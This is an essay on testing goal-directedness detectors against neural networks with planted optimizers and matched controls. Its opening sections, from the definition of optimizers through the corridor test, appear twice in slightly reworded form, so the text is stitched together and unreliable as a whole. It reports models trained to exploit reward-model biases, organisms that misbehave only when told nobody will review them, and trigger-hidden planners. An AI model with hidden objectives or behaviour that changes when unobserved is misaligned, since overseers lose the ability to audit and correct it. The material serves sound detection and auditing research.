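# Testing agent-discovery algorithms and goal-directedness measures on networks with planted optimizers

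## What it means to find an optimizer in a network, and why known cases are needed

Agent-discovery algorithms and goal-directedness measures are methods for working out whether a system pursues a goal, and which goal. AI safety researchers developed them mainly with neural networks in mind. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program scores well on a chosen measure, such as the share of mazes it solves. It is hard to tell from the score how the trained network achieves it. The network may have stored a suitable response for each kind of situation, or it may predict the results of various actions each time and choose the action with the best result. In the second case, training has produced an optimizer inside the network, and the optimizer's criterion for the best result may differ from the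 measure the trainers chose.

### Optimizers inside trained networks

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Route-finding software meets this definition, but a bottle cap does not, because its designer did the searching for a way to keep the water in. Training is also an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the weights. If the trained network is an optimizer too, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the one training used, and the mesa-objective is the one the network's own search uses. In plainer words, a planner is the part of a network that compares possible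 actions by their predicted outcomes, and its target is the outcome it selects for.

Their maze example shows how a network can learn an unintended target. Training rewards a network for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour one target over the other. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the network may head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects.

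Training a network is often compared to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and produced creatures with objectives of their own. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives contraception and the taste for sweet food as examples. It adds that a model can acquire its own objective whenever gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights) trains something flexible enough, even if the task is only to predict the next word. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as an evocative analogy but do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

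Why would training build a planner when a store of good responses would do? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model. Training has a budget of P bits of "optimization power", where one bit halves the set of candidate solutions, and it must cope with N situations that each need a different response. Building a network that can do x bits of searching at run time uses up f(x) of the budget. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, while the run-time search applies in full to whichever situation arises. Each situation therefore receives

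(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. If f is smooth and each further bit costs more than the one before, this sum peaks where f′(x) = N. Run-time search is worth having until one more bit of it costs N bits of training. With few situations, stored responses win; with very many, a planner does. The model simplifies a good deal, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, but the extremes look right. Simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, whereas the strongest chess and Go programs of 2019 had search built in. A lookup table, which learns the answer to each input separately, can never be an optimizer however well it plays, and that makes tables useful for comparison later on.

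In 2019 nobody had a clear example of an optimizer learned by a network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes one in a network that learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, from reward alone. The researchers found the internal channels that hold the planned path, the components that extend the path to the squares a move would reach, and a learned value function. They concluded that agentic mesa-optimizers do exist. Reaching that conclusion required close analysis of one network on one puzzle. Earlier probes, simple classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

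Hubinger and colleagues expected optimizers to be hard to detect because neural networks are hard to interpret and there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. Their paper does define the word in its introduction, but the definition relies on "searching" and on an objective that is "explicitly represented", and neither phrase settles what to conclude from a given set of weights. For example, it is unclear whether a network that scores two actions side by side and outputs the higher-scoring one has searched. Verification software, which proves mathematically that a network has some property, could not help either, because nobody had a formal specification of optimization for it to check. Agent-discovery algorithms and goal-directedness measures are based on formal definitions of being an agent and of pursuing a goal, which are related to optimization but may not coincide with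 it.

### Causes, decisions and utilities

Both methods use terms from the study of causes and decisions. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. One example is "take the umbrella if the forecast mentions rain; otherwise, toss a coin to decide."

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to their direct effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas connection and the knob determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks any meat on the grill. An intervention sets one variable by overriding its usual causes and leaves the other causal relationships unchanged. For example, pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match sets the flame regardless of the knob's position. This changes how the meat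 cooks but not the gas level, because the effects of an intervention travel only along the arrows. Experiments therefore reveal more than observation does. The flame and the gas level rise and fall together in ordinary use, and an observer can learn which one causes the other only by intervening on each.

Nothing in that graph has a goal yet, so we can add a cook who sets the knob to make a meal for a guest. A decision variable is one whose value an agent chooses, here the knob setting. A utility variable records how well things turn out from the agent's point of view, here how much the guest enjoys the meal. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

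Expected utility is the average utility of an action, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the cook thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the guest likes meat rare and a 0.3 chance that the guest likes it well done. A guest who gets the preferred meat has a utility of 1. A guest who wanted it rare and gets it well done has 0.6, and one who wanted it well done and gets it rare has 0. A low flame, which leaves the meat rare, has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. A high flame, which leaves it well done, has a slightly higher expected utility of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72, even though the guest probably prefers rare.

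A Markov decision process is a sequence of such choices. At each step, the system is in some state and an action is taken. The next state depends only on the current state and that action, possibly with some randomness. Walking home through a town roughly fits this description, because the next corner depends on the current corner and the turn taken there, not on the earlier route. Each state also has a utility, which in this example could be slightly negative at every corner except home.

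### Two ideas and their common source

The agent-discovery algorithm in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is based on the idea that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a system is goal-directed to the extent that its behavior can be predicted from a goal. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers, which trace their ideas to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

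Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, began with the problem of predicting a chess computer's next move. An opponent could take the physical stance and trace the currents through the circuits, which would work in principle and is hopeless in practice. The design stance, which means predicting from the program on the assumption that nothing breaks down, was already out of reach for the best machines of the day, even for the people who built them. That leaves the intentional stance. The opponent treats the machine as a rational agent, credits it with certain information and certain goals, and predicts the move that would serve those goals best. People do this with animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, nobody needs a theory of mouse brains to say which way it will go. (Mice and cheese turn up again as the running example in both of the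 later papers.)

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. He raised a problem case himself. The lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly as a rational lectern would if it desired above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world. He answered that the strategy adds no predictive power here, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and tailored the desire to fit. Hubinger and colleagues face the same problem with a bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A usable measure needs some way to rule out such empty goals. MacDermott and colleagues do this by scoring goals over outcomes in the world and excluding the system's own actions.

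Kenton and colleagues take a causal reading of Dennett, on which agents are systems "moved by reasons". A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe cuts the flow as well as a deliberate plug would, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Their thermostat is a harder case. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it does not count as an agent on its own. The thermostat together with its designers does count, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in machine learning as an agent, but generally not the trained policy once its weights are fixed.

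MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness applies to a fixed policy, but Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent may exclude the same policy. The two methods can therefore give opposite results on one finished network and both be correct by their own definitions.

### Why a detector needs cases with known answers

A detector is any procedure that takes a network and judges whether, or how strongly, the network pursues a goal. Suppose a detector reports that the goal of the network from the red-door mazes is to reach red things. The training records cannot confirm this, because doors and red things always coincided in training. New mazes with blue doors help, but a network that heads for red objects may be running a stored reflex with no planner behind it, and Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal algorithm, not its behaviour. Reading the weights would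 settle the question, and analysts managed to do so for the Sokoban network, but someone who could do it for every network would have little need for a detector. On an ordinary network, then, we cannot tell whether a detector's verdict is right.

Behaviour alone is a weak guide even to which goal an agent has. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer sees everything relevant and can design any environment, and the agent maximises its utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. The paper considers these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

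Doctors handle this sort of problem by trying a new diagnostic test on patients whose condition they have already established by other means. With networks, an experimenter can create the known cases. A planted optimizer is a planner with a known target that the experimenter has built or trained into a network. A control network is known to contain no planner and is matched to a planted network in its task or behaviour. Reporting an optimizer in a control network is a false positive, and failing to detect a planted one or naming the wrong target is a miss. The corridor test, a task with two planted networks and two controls, is small enough to work through by hand.

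*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and finds questionable assumptions both in approaches that study behaviour and in approaches that look inside the system. If so, it makes no sense to talk of a "right answer". Dennett gave a partial reply in 1981, that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts, once adopted, is a perfectly objective matter. Planted networks allow a narrower reply, which I think is enough. The person who built the network knows whether it contains a given planner with a given target, whatever the truth about goals in general. A good score therefore shows skill at finding planners, and bears on goal-directedness in the wider sense only if planners are what one cares about.

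## What it means to find an optimizer in a network, and why known cases are needed

Agent-discovery algorithms and goal-directedness measures are methods for working out whether a system pursues a goal, and which goal that is. AI safety researchers developed them mainly for neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program scores well on some chosen measure, such as the share of mazes it solves. The score reveals little about how the network achieves it. The network may have stored a suitable response for each kind of situation, or it may work out each response by predicting where various actions would lead and choosing the one with the best outcome. In the second case, training has produced an optimizer inside the network, and the optimizer's criterion for "best" may differ from the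 measure the trainers chose.

### Optimizers inside trained networks

The standard account of this possibility is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Route-finding software is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is also an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the weights. When the trained network is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. They distinguish the base objective, which training used, from the mesa-objective, which the network's own search uses. More plainly, a planner is the part of a network that compares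 possible actions by their predicted outcomes, and its target is the outcome it selects for.

Their maze example shows how a network can learn an unintended target. Training rewards the network for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same score, so the reward does not favour either target. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the network may head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects.

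Optimizers that arise in training are often compared to humans, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who have objectives of their own. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives contraception and the taste for sweet food as examples. It adds that a model can acquire its own objective whenever gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights) trains something flexible enough, even if the task is only to predict the next word. Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious, offering evolution as an evocative analogy that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny.

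Why would training build a planner when a store of good responses would do? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model. Training has a budget of P bits of "optimization power", where one bit halves the set of candidate solutions, and it must cope with N situations that each need a different response. Building a network that can do x bits of searching at run time uses up f(x) of the budget. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, while the run-time search applies in full to whichever situation arises. Each situation therefore receives

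(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. If f is smooth and each further bit costs more than the one before, this sum peaks where f′(x) = N. Run-time search is worth having until one more bit of it costs N bits of training. With few situations, stored responses win; with very many, a planner does. The model simplifies a good deal, as Hubinger and colleagues admit, but the extremes look right. Simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe, whereas the best chess and Go programs of 2019 had search built in. A lookup table, which learns the answer to each input separately, can never be an optimizer however well it plays, and that makes tables useful for comparison.

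In 2019 nobody had a clear example of a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that is itself an optimizer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes one: a network that learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, from reward alone. The paper identifies the internal channels that hold the planned path, the components that extend the path to the squares a move would reach, and a learned value function. It concludes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. This finding required close analysis of one network on one puzzle. Earlier attempts used probes, which are simple classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, but the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

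Hubinger and colleagues expected optimizers to be difficult to detect because neural networks are hard to interpret and there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. Their paper does define the word in its introduction, but the definition relies on "searching" and on an "explicitly represented" objective, and neither phrase settles what to conclude from a given set of weights. For example, it is unclear whether a network that scores two actions side by side and outputs the higher one has searched. Verification software, which proves that a network has some property, could not help either, because nobody had a formal specification of optimization for it to check. Agent-discovery algorithms and goal-directedness measures do rest on formal definitions, but these define being an agent and pursuing a goal, which are related to optimization and may not coincide with it.

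### Causes, decisions and utilities

Both methods use terms from the study of causes and of decisions. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. "Take the umbrella if the forecast mentions rain, otherwise toss a coin to decide" is a policy.

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to their direct effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas connection and the knob determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks any meat on the grill. An intervention sets one variable by overriding its usual causes and leaves the other causal links intact. For example, pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match sets the flame regardless of the knob's position. This changes how the meat cooks but not the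 gas level, because the effects of an intervention travel only along the arrows. Flame and gas level rise and fall together in ordinary use, so an observer has to intervene on each to learn which causes the other.

Nothing in that graph has a goal yet, so we can add a cook who sets the knob and wants a guest to enjoy the meal. The knob setting is then a decision variable, a variable whose value an agent chooses. The guest's enjoyment is a utility variable, which records how well things turn out by the agent's standards. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with its decision and utility variables marked.

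Expected utility is the average utility of an action, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In an invented example, the cook thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the guest likes meat rare and a 0.3 chance that the guest likes it well done. The utility is 1 if the guest gets the preferred meat, 0.6 if the guest wanted it rare and gets it well done, and 0 if the guest wanted it well done and gets it rare. A low flame, which leaves the meat rare, has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. A high flame, which cooks it well done, has 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. The high flame therefore has a slightly higher expected utility, even though the guest probably prefers rare.

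A Markov decision process is a sequence of such choices. At each step, the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, possibly with some randomness. Walking home through a town is roughly like this, since the next corner depends on the walker's current corner and the turn taken there, not on the earlier route. Each state also has a utility, such as a small negative value for every corner that is not home.

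### Two ideas and their common source

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its method on the idea that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on the idea that a system is goal-directed to the extent that a goal predicts what it does. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers, and both trace their idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

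Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, began with the problem of predicting a chess computer's next move. An opponent could take the physical stance and trace the currents through the circuits, which would work in principle and is hopeless in practice. The design stance, which means predicting from the program on the assumption that nothing breaks down, was already out of reach for the best machines of the day, even for the people who built them. That leaves the intentional stance. The opponent treats the machine as a rational agent, credits it with certain information and certain goals, and predicts the move that would serve those goals best. People do this with animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, nobody needs a theory of mouse brains to predict which way it will go. (Mice and cheese turn up again as the running example in both of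 the later papers.)

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. He acknowledged that the lectern in his lecture room behaves exactly as a rational lectern would if it desired above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world. He answered that the strategy adds no predictive power here, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to fit. Hubinger and colleagues face the same problem with their bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A usable measure needs some protection against such empty goals. MacDermott and colleagues provide it by scoring goals over outcomes in the world and excluding the system's own actions.

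Kenton and colleagues give a causal reading of Dennett's idea that agents are systems "moved by reasons". On this reading, an agent would adapt if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe cuts the flow as well as a deliberate plug would, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is a harder case. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before and fails the test. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in machine learning as an agent, but generally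 not the trained policy once its weights are fixed.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure applies to a fixed policy as it stands, but Kenton and colleagues' definition may rule out the same policy as an agent. The two methods can therefore give opposite results on the same finished network, and both can be correct by their own definitions.

### Why a detector needs cases with known answers

A detector is any procedure that takes a network and returns a verdict on whether, or how strongly, the network pursues a goal. Suppose a detector reports that the network from the red-door mazes has the goal of reaching red things. We cannot check this verdict from the training records, because doors and red things always coincided. Testing the network in new mazes with blue doors helps, but a network that heads for red objects may be running a stored reflex without any planning, and Hubinger and colleagues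 define an optimizer by its internal algorithm rather than its behaviour. Analysts managed to work out the Sokoban network's algorithm from its weights, but someone who could do that for every network would hardly need a detector. On an ordinary network, then, we cannot tell a wrong verdict from a right one.

Behaviour alone is weak evidence even of which goal an agent has. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal only if the observer sees everything relevant and can design environments at will, and the agent maximises its utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. The paper considers these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

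Doctors try a new diagnostic test on patients whose condition they have already established by other means. Experimenters can test an optimizer detector similarly, on networks they have prepared themselves. A planted optimizer is a planner with a known target that the experimenter has built or trained into a network. A control network is known to contain no planner and is matched to a planted network in its task or behaviour. A false positive occurs when the detector reports an optimizer in a control network, and a miss occurs when it overlooks a planted optimizer or names the wrong target. The corridor test, a task with two planted networks and two controls, is small enough to work through by hand.

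*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and finds problems both with studying behaviour and with looking inside the system. If so, it makes no sense to speak of a "right answer". Dennett gave a partial reply in 1981, that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective matter. Planted networks allow a narrower reply, which seems sufficient. Whether a network contains a particular planner with a particular target is a fact about its construction, and the person who built it knows the answer whatever the truth about goals in general. A good score therefore shows skill at finding planners, and is evidence about detecting goal-directedness more broadly only to the extent that the two coincide.

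A network can contain a planner that does not always determine its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines Leela Chess Zero, a chess-playing network whose look-ahead finds correct tactical solutions that the final layers sometimes override in favour of safer play. When the researchers steered the network against this learned preference for safety, it solved most of the puzzles whose solutions had been overridden. A detector should report an optimizer here if the criterion is internal structure, but perhaps not if the criterion is whether the planner's target predicts the moves. Anyone who plants a planner should therefore check that it drives the output, and decide beforehand which verdict will count as correct.

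Neither of the two main papers tested its method on a network with a planted optimizer, and no other published trial appears to have done so. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, their algorithms recover the correct diagram of agents, decisions and utilities. They then reasoned through examples on graphs they had drawn by hand, including a mouse on ice, a content recommender, and a chain of three variables with no agent in it. They knew the right answers for these graphs, but they ran no experiment on a trained network. MacDermott and colleagues, who call the agent-discovery algorithm theoretical, tested their own goal-directedness measure in a single small environment called CliffWorld. It is a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the agent must get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it that way.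 They scored policies with more and less randomness mixed in, and policies that were optimal for easier and harder goals. The one neural network they describe represented candidate goals, not the system under test, and they leave network agents to future work.

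## Building the test networks and their controls

Building a set of test networks takes five steps. In order, the builder chooses a task, plants a planner with a target, verifies that the planting worked, builds matched controls, and records the correct answer for each network. The detector runs only after these steps, because a builder who has already seen a surprising result will be tempted to accept it as correct, and "optimizer" is a loose enough word that they can usually find an argument for doing so.

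### Choosing a task: the corridor test

A planner and a stored response can give identical outputs as long as actions have their usual effects, so the experimenter must be able to change those effects to tell them apart. The task should also have more than one possible goal, so that a detector can be wrong about which one the network pursues. If the task is small enough to write out in full, readers can check every claim about it by hand.

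The corridor test does all this with a simple setup. A corridor has a left cell and a right cell, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be in either. The network receives the cheese's side, S, and a landing table, which gives the cell that each of two actions, "left" and "right", leads to. It then takes an action D and lands in cell X. Under the normal table, each action leads to the cell of the same name, and the reversed table swaps them. Under the "always left" table, both actions lead to the left cell, and under "always right", both lead to the right cell. These are the only four possible tables, so the network can receive only eight different inputs.

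Planner P works out where each action would land and picks the one that lands on the cheese. Planner Q also works out where each action would land, but picks the one that lands left, wherever the cheese is. When both actions lead to the same cell, P and Q choose between them at random with equal probability. The controls are reflex R, which always plays D = S, and constant K, which always plays left. The entries below follow from these definitions and are not experimental results.

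| Network | Normal table | Reversed table | Always left, always right | Planner and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | cheese's side | opposite side | coin toss | planner, target: the cheese |
| Q | left | right | coin toss | planner, target: the left cell |
| R | cheese's side | cheese's side | cheese's side | none |
| K | left | left | left | none |

Under the normal table, P and R behave alike, and so do Q and K. Under the reversed table, P still reaches the cheese every time but R never does, and Q still lands left but K lands right.

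### Planting the planner

Writing the weights directly leaves the least doubt about what the network contains. For the corridor test, a person can do it with pencil and paper. Let −1 stand for left and +1 for right, let g be the target cell, and let t be the cell where a given action lands. The action's score is

max(0, g + t − 1) + max(0, −g − t − 1)

The first term is 1 if g and t are both right, the second is 1 if both are left, and otherwise both terms are 0. An action therefore scores 1 if it lands on the target and 0 otherwise. Each term is one hidden unit, which adds up weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive. Four such units score both actions, and the output is the action with the higher score. Setting g = S gives P, and fixing g at −1 gives Q, so the two planners differ only in the weights that supply g. R needs a single connection from S to the output, and K needs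 only a constant.

Larger programs call for a tool. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers can then calibrate interpretability tools on networks they fully understand. Language models can now write weights themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write, in one reply and without tools, a network that plays the arcade game Breakout. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, so networks written this way still need checking. The version they studied most closely uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Two language models, given the weights and the game's rules but told not to run the network, each translated it back into ordinary code. Both translations chose the same move as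 the network in all 49,189 game states tested. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a related method in which an AI agent writes weights from explanations, without a compiler.

A network can have fully known weights without being a planted optimizer. Astra's Breakout network predicts the column where the ball will land and moves the paddle towards it. It never compares its possible moves by their results, and when Goworek and colleagues ran it on a version of the game with left and right swapped, it scored 0.5. Under the definition of a planner used here, the network is a control, and it is unusually well documented.

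A second approach is to build a planning module into the architecture and train the rest. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing network that estimates how much reward each action will bring by running a tree search over its own internal representation of future states. The design guarantees that the search exists, but training sets the numbers it compares, so the builder doesn't know the planner's target. The builder can choose the target by fixing the scoring part by hand. A small grid-world model in the forum post *trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer* works roughly this way, looking one step ahead and learning from an explicit reward function. The rest of the network may still not use the module's answer.

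Training a network to imitate a planner gives the weakest guarantee that the network itself plans, because the builder knows only how the teacher works. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites one such network, Searchformer, which was trained to imitate the route-finding algorithm A*. The paper also constructs a k-layer transformer that searches a graph with a look-ahead of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which comes to 5 steps for five layers and 9 for six. If a student network has too few layers for its teacher's look-ahead, it may match the teacher's answers by a simpler method. The corridor test has the same problem. A student that sees only the normal table gets the same training data from P as from R, and a student that sees all eight inputs can memorize the eight answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce a planner, as it seems to have done in the Sokoban network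 of *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but then the correct account of how the network works is itself a research finding and cannot serve as an answer key.

One compromise between writing weights and imitation is to train a network to carry out a known circuit. *InterpBench* (2024) provides transformers trained this way, whose weights and activations (the internal numbers a network computes on a given input) resemble those of ordinary trained networks. The training swaps activations between runs on different inputs and pushes the output to change as the known program's output would. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a recipe for making several such networks. It starts from a compiled program, sets up a random network with at least as many layers and attention heads as the compiled program, and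 trains it until the program is an accurate causal description of it. The recipe can also start from different programs for the same task, as a matched pair of planner and control requires. However, the larger networks may contain much machinery unrelated to the program.

### Verifying the plant

Two interventions together show whether the planner is present and working. In the first, the builder changes only the target. If g in network Q changes from −1 to +1, Q should land on the right under both the normal and the reversed table. The builder cannot do this to R, because no part of R represents a target.

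In the second test, the builder disables the planner by setting its hidden units to zero. Both of P's scores are then 0, the output becomes a coin toss, and P's success at reaching the cheese under the normal table drops from 100% to 50%. By itself, this test shows only that the disabled part matters, because cutting R's only connection causes the same drop. The change of target shows what the part selects for.

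Both interventions need the reversed table as well as the normal one. Suppose a builder places P's planner in a network that also has R's reflex, which adds a bonus w to the score of the action named after the cheese's side. Under the normal table, the planner and reflex favor the same action, so disabling the planner changes nothing. Under the reversed table, the action that reaches the cheese scores 1 and the action favored by the reflex scores w. With w = 0.5, the network follows the planner and reaches the cheese. With w = 1.5, it follows the reflex and misses the cheese every time, even though its planner works. Leela Chess Zero has a similar conflict, since its final layers sometimes override its look-ahead.

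A large language model has no labelled connection carrying its target, so verification has to be less direct. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set out to train a model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of these programs, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and held back five. The model exploited the held-back biases too. It also tended to exploit new biases described only in a news article in its prompt, and it acted on such articles more than on ones describing the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. Versions trained without the invented documents showed much less of this.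 Adding a new bias resembles changing the target, since it changes what the objective requires while the weights stay fixed. The results are good evidence for a general objective, but they don't show whether a planner produces the behaviour. Marks and colleagues define an objective by consistent behaviour and don't require the model to represent it internally.

A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known trait. Most have a planted behaviour, which is easier to install and check than an objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 language models, and confirmed that each model showed its behaviour more often than the original model did before this training. This is a modest requirement. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models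 via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, later applied a preregistered check of how clearly AuditBench models differ from the original, and used only seven of them.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) measures how often the behaviour occurs with its trigger present and how often it occurs on the same inputs with the trigger removed. The second measurement is useful because a high rate with the trigger present could also come from a model that gives the planted answer to everything, like network K.

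### Plants that invite misses

Some planted networks should be hard to detect, because a test set of easy cases would make any detector look better than it is. The simplest way to make detection harder is to add noise. Suppose a noisy version of P picks the better action 70% of the time (an invented figure). Over 20 trials under the normal table, it would reach the cheese 14 times on average, and choosing by coin toss would do at least that well about 6% of the time. A detector that samples behaviour could easily miss the planner, even though the planner is intact.

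The planner can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. The grid-world post treats the model as free to do as it likes once its vertical coordinate reaches 6. In the corridor test, a network could always play left unless an extra input carries a secret 20-digit binary code, in which case it would plan as P does. Without the code, its behavior is indistinguishable from K's, and a random guess at the code has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of being right.

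Kane and colleagues built a realistic version from an 8-billion-parameter language model. Their five organisms misbehave, for instance by leaving out safety warnings, only when the prompt indicates that nobody will review the reply. Each has a matching control that always behaves well. Ten kinds of prompting attack, each tested with 100 replies per model, elicited the bad behaviour from organisms and controls at indistinguishable rates. Further training on blatant examples of the behaviour, restricted to about 5% of the parameters, did separate them, because the organisms learned it faster than the controls. An auditor may therefore need permission to alter a network as well as prompt it.

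A target can also go undetected because no one thought to measure it. With Q, for example, anyone who records only whether the network reaches the cheese sees it succeed half the time, as it would by choosing at random, and could conclude that it has no goal.

The post *three types of model organism* calls deliberately difficult models "worst-case". The hope is that a technique that succeeds on them will also succeed on easier, real models. One commenter called that hope a poor security mindset, and another said that a model organism can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. The objection seems right for the corridor test too, because a detector that finds every planted optimizer on a short list might still miss one designed by a more imaginative builder.

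### Controls that invite false positives

R and K are the basic controls, because each copies a planner's behaviour under the normal table without doing any planning. A harder control is a lookup table that stores P's answer to each of the eight inputs, including the coin tosses, so it behaves identically to P under every landing table. Any detector that examines only inputs and outputs must give P and the lookup table the same verdict. If the answer key is based on internal structure, one of those verdicts will be wrong.

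A larger task weakens this control. With n cells, the cheese can lie in any of n places and each of the two actions can land in any of n cells, which makes n³ possible inputs. There are 8 inputs for two cells and a million for a hundred. A table copied from a sample of P's behaviour would then be missing some inputs, and testing on those inputs would distinguish it from P.

Planted and control networks should also be made by the same method, so that they don't differ in ways unrelated to planning. In the Breakout network that Astra wrote, about 4% of the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. In a conventionally trained network for the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a median size of 0.08. If every planted network is hand-written and every control is trained, a detector that reads weights can score perfectly by counting zeros. *InterpBench*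 reports a related problem with Tracr's transformers, most of whose weights and activations are zero.

Goworek and colleagues also made controls by shuffling the weights within each matrix, which keeps the weights' overall statistics but destroys the mechanism. Two leading language models that had identified every game-playing network from its weights did no better than chance on the shuffled versions. A shuffled network plays badly, so it matches the original's weight statistics but not its behaviour. A thorough test therefore also needs controls that match the original's behaviour.

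### Writing the answer key

For each network, the key records whether it contains a planner, what the target is, and under which conditions the planner drives the output. The key must also settle disputable cases. Whether P searches is debatable, but it compares actions by their predicted outcomes, so the key for the corridor test counts it as a planner. A stricter rule would make P and Q controls and leave no planners in the test. The key should also state what each method's own definition implies, since Kenton and colleagues' algorithm may be working as intended if it finds no agent in P once the weights are frozen.

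Marks and colleagues had one team train the model and four others investigate it without knowing its objective. The graders accepted a report only if it traced the behaviour to the reward-model biases and identified more than 90% of them. Before the audits began, the builders confirmed that the model could list all 52 biases when asked directly, so a failed audit could not be blamed on the model not knowing them.

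### What planting leaves behind

Even a verified planted optimizer can be too easy to find if the network's activations or behaviour are unusual. Agent-discovery algorithms and MEG use only the network's behaviour, so unusual behaviour can make detection easier for them but unusual activations cannot. Either can make detection easier for methods that use the network's internals.

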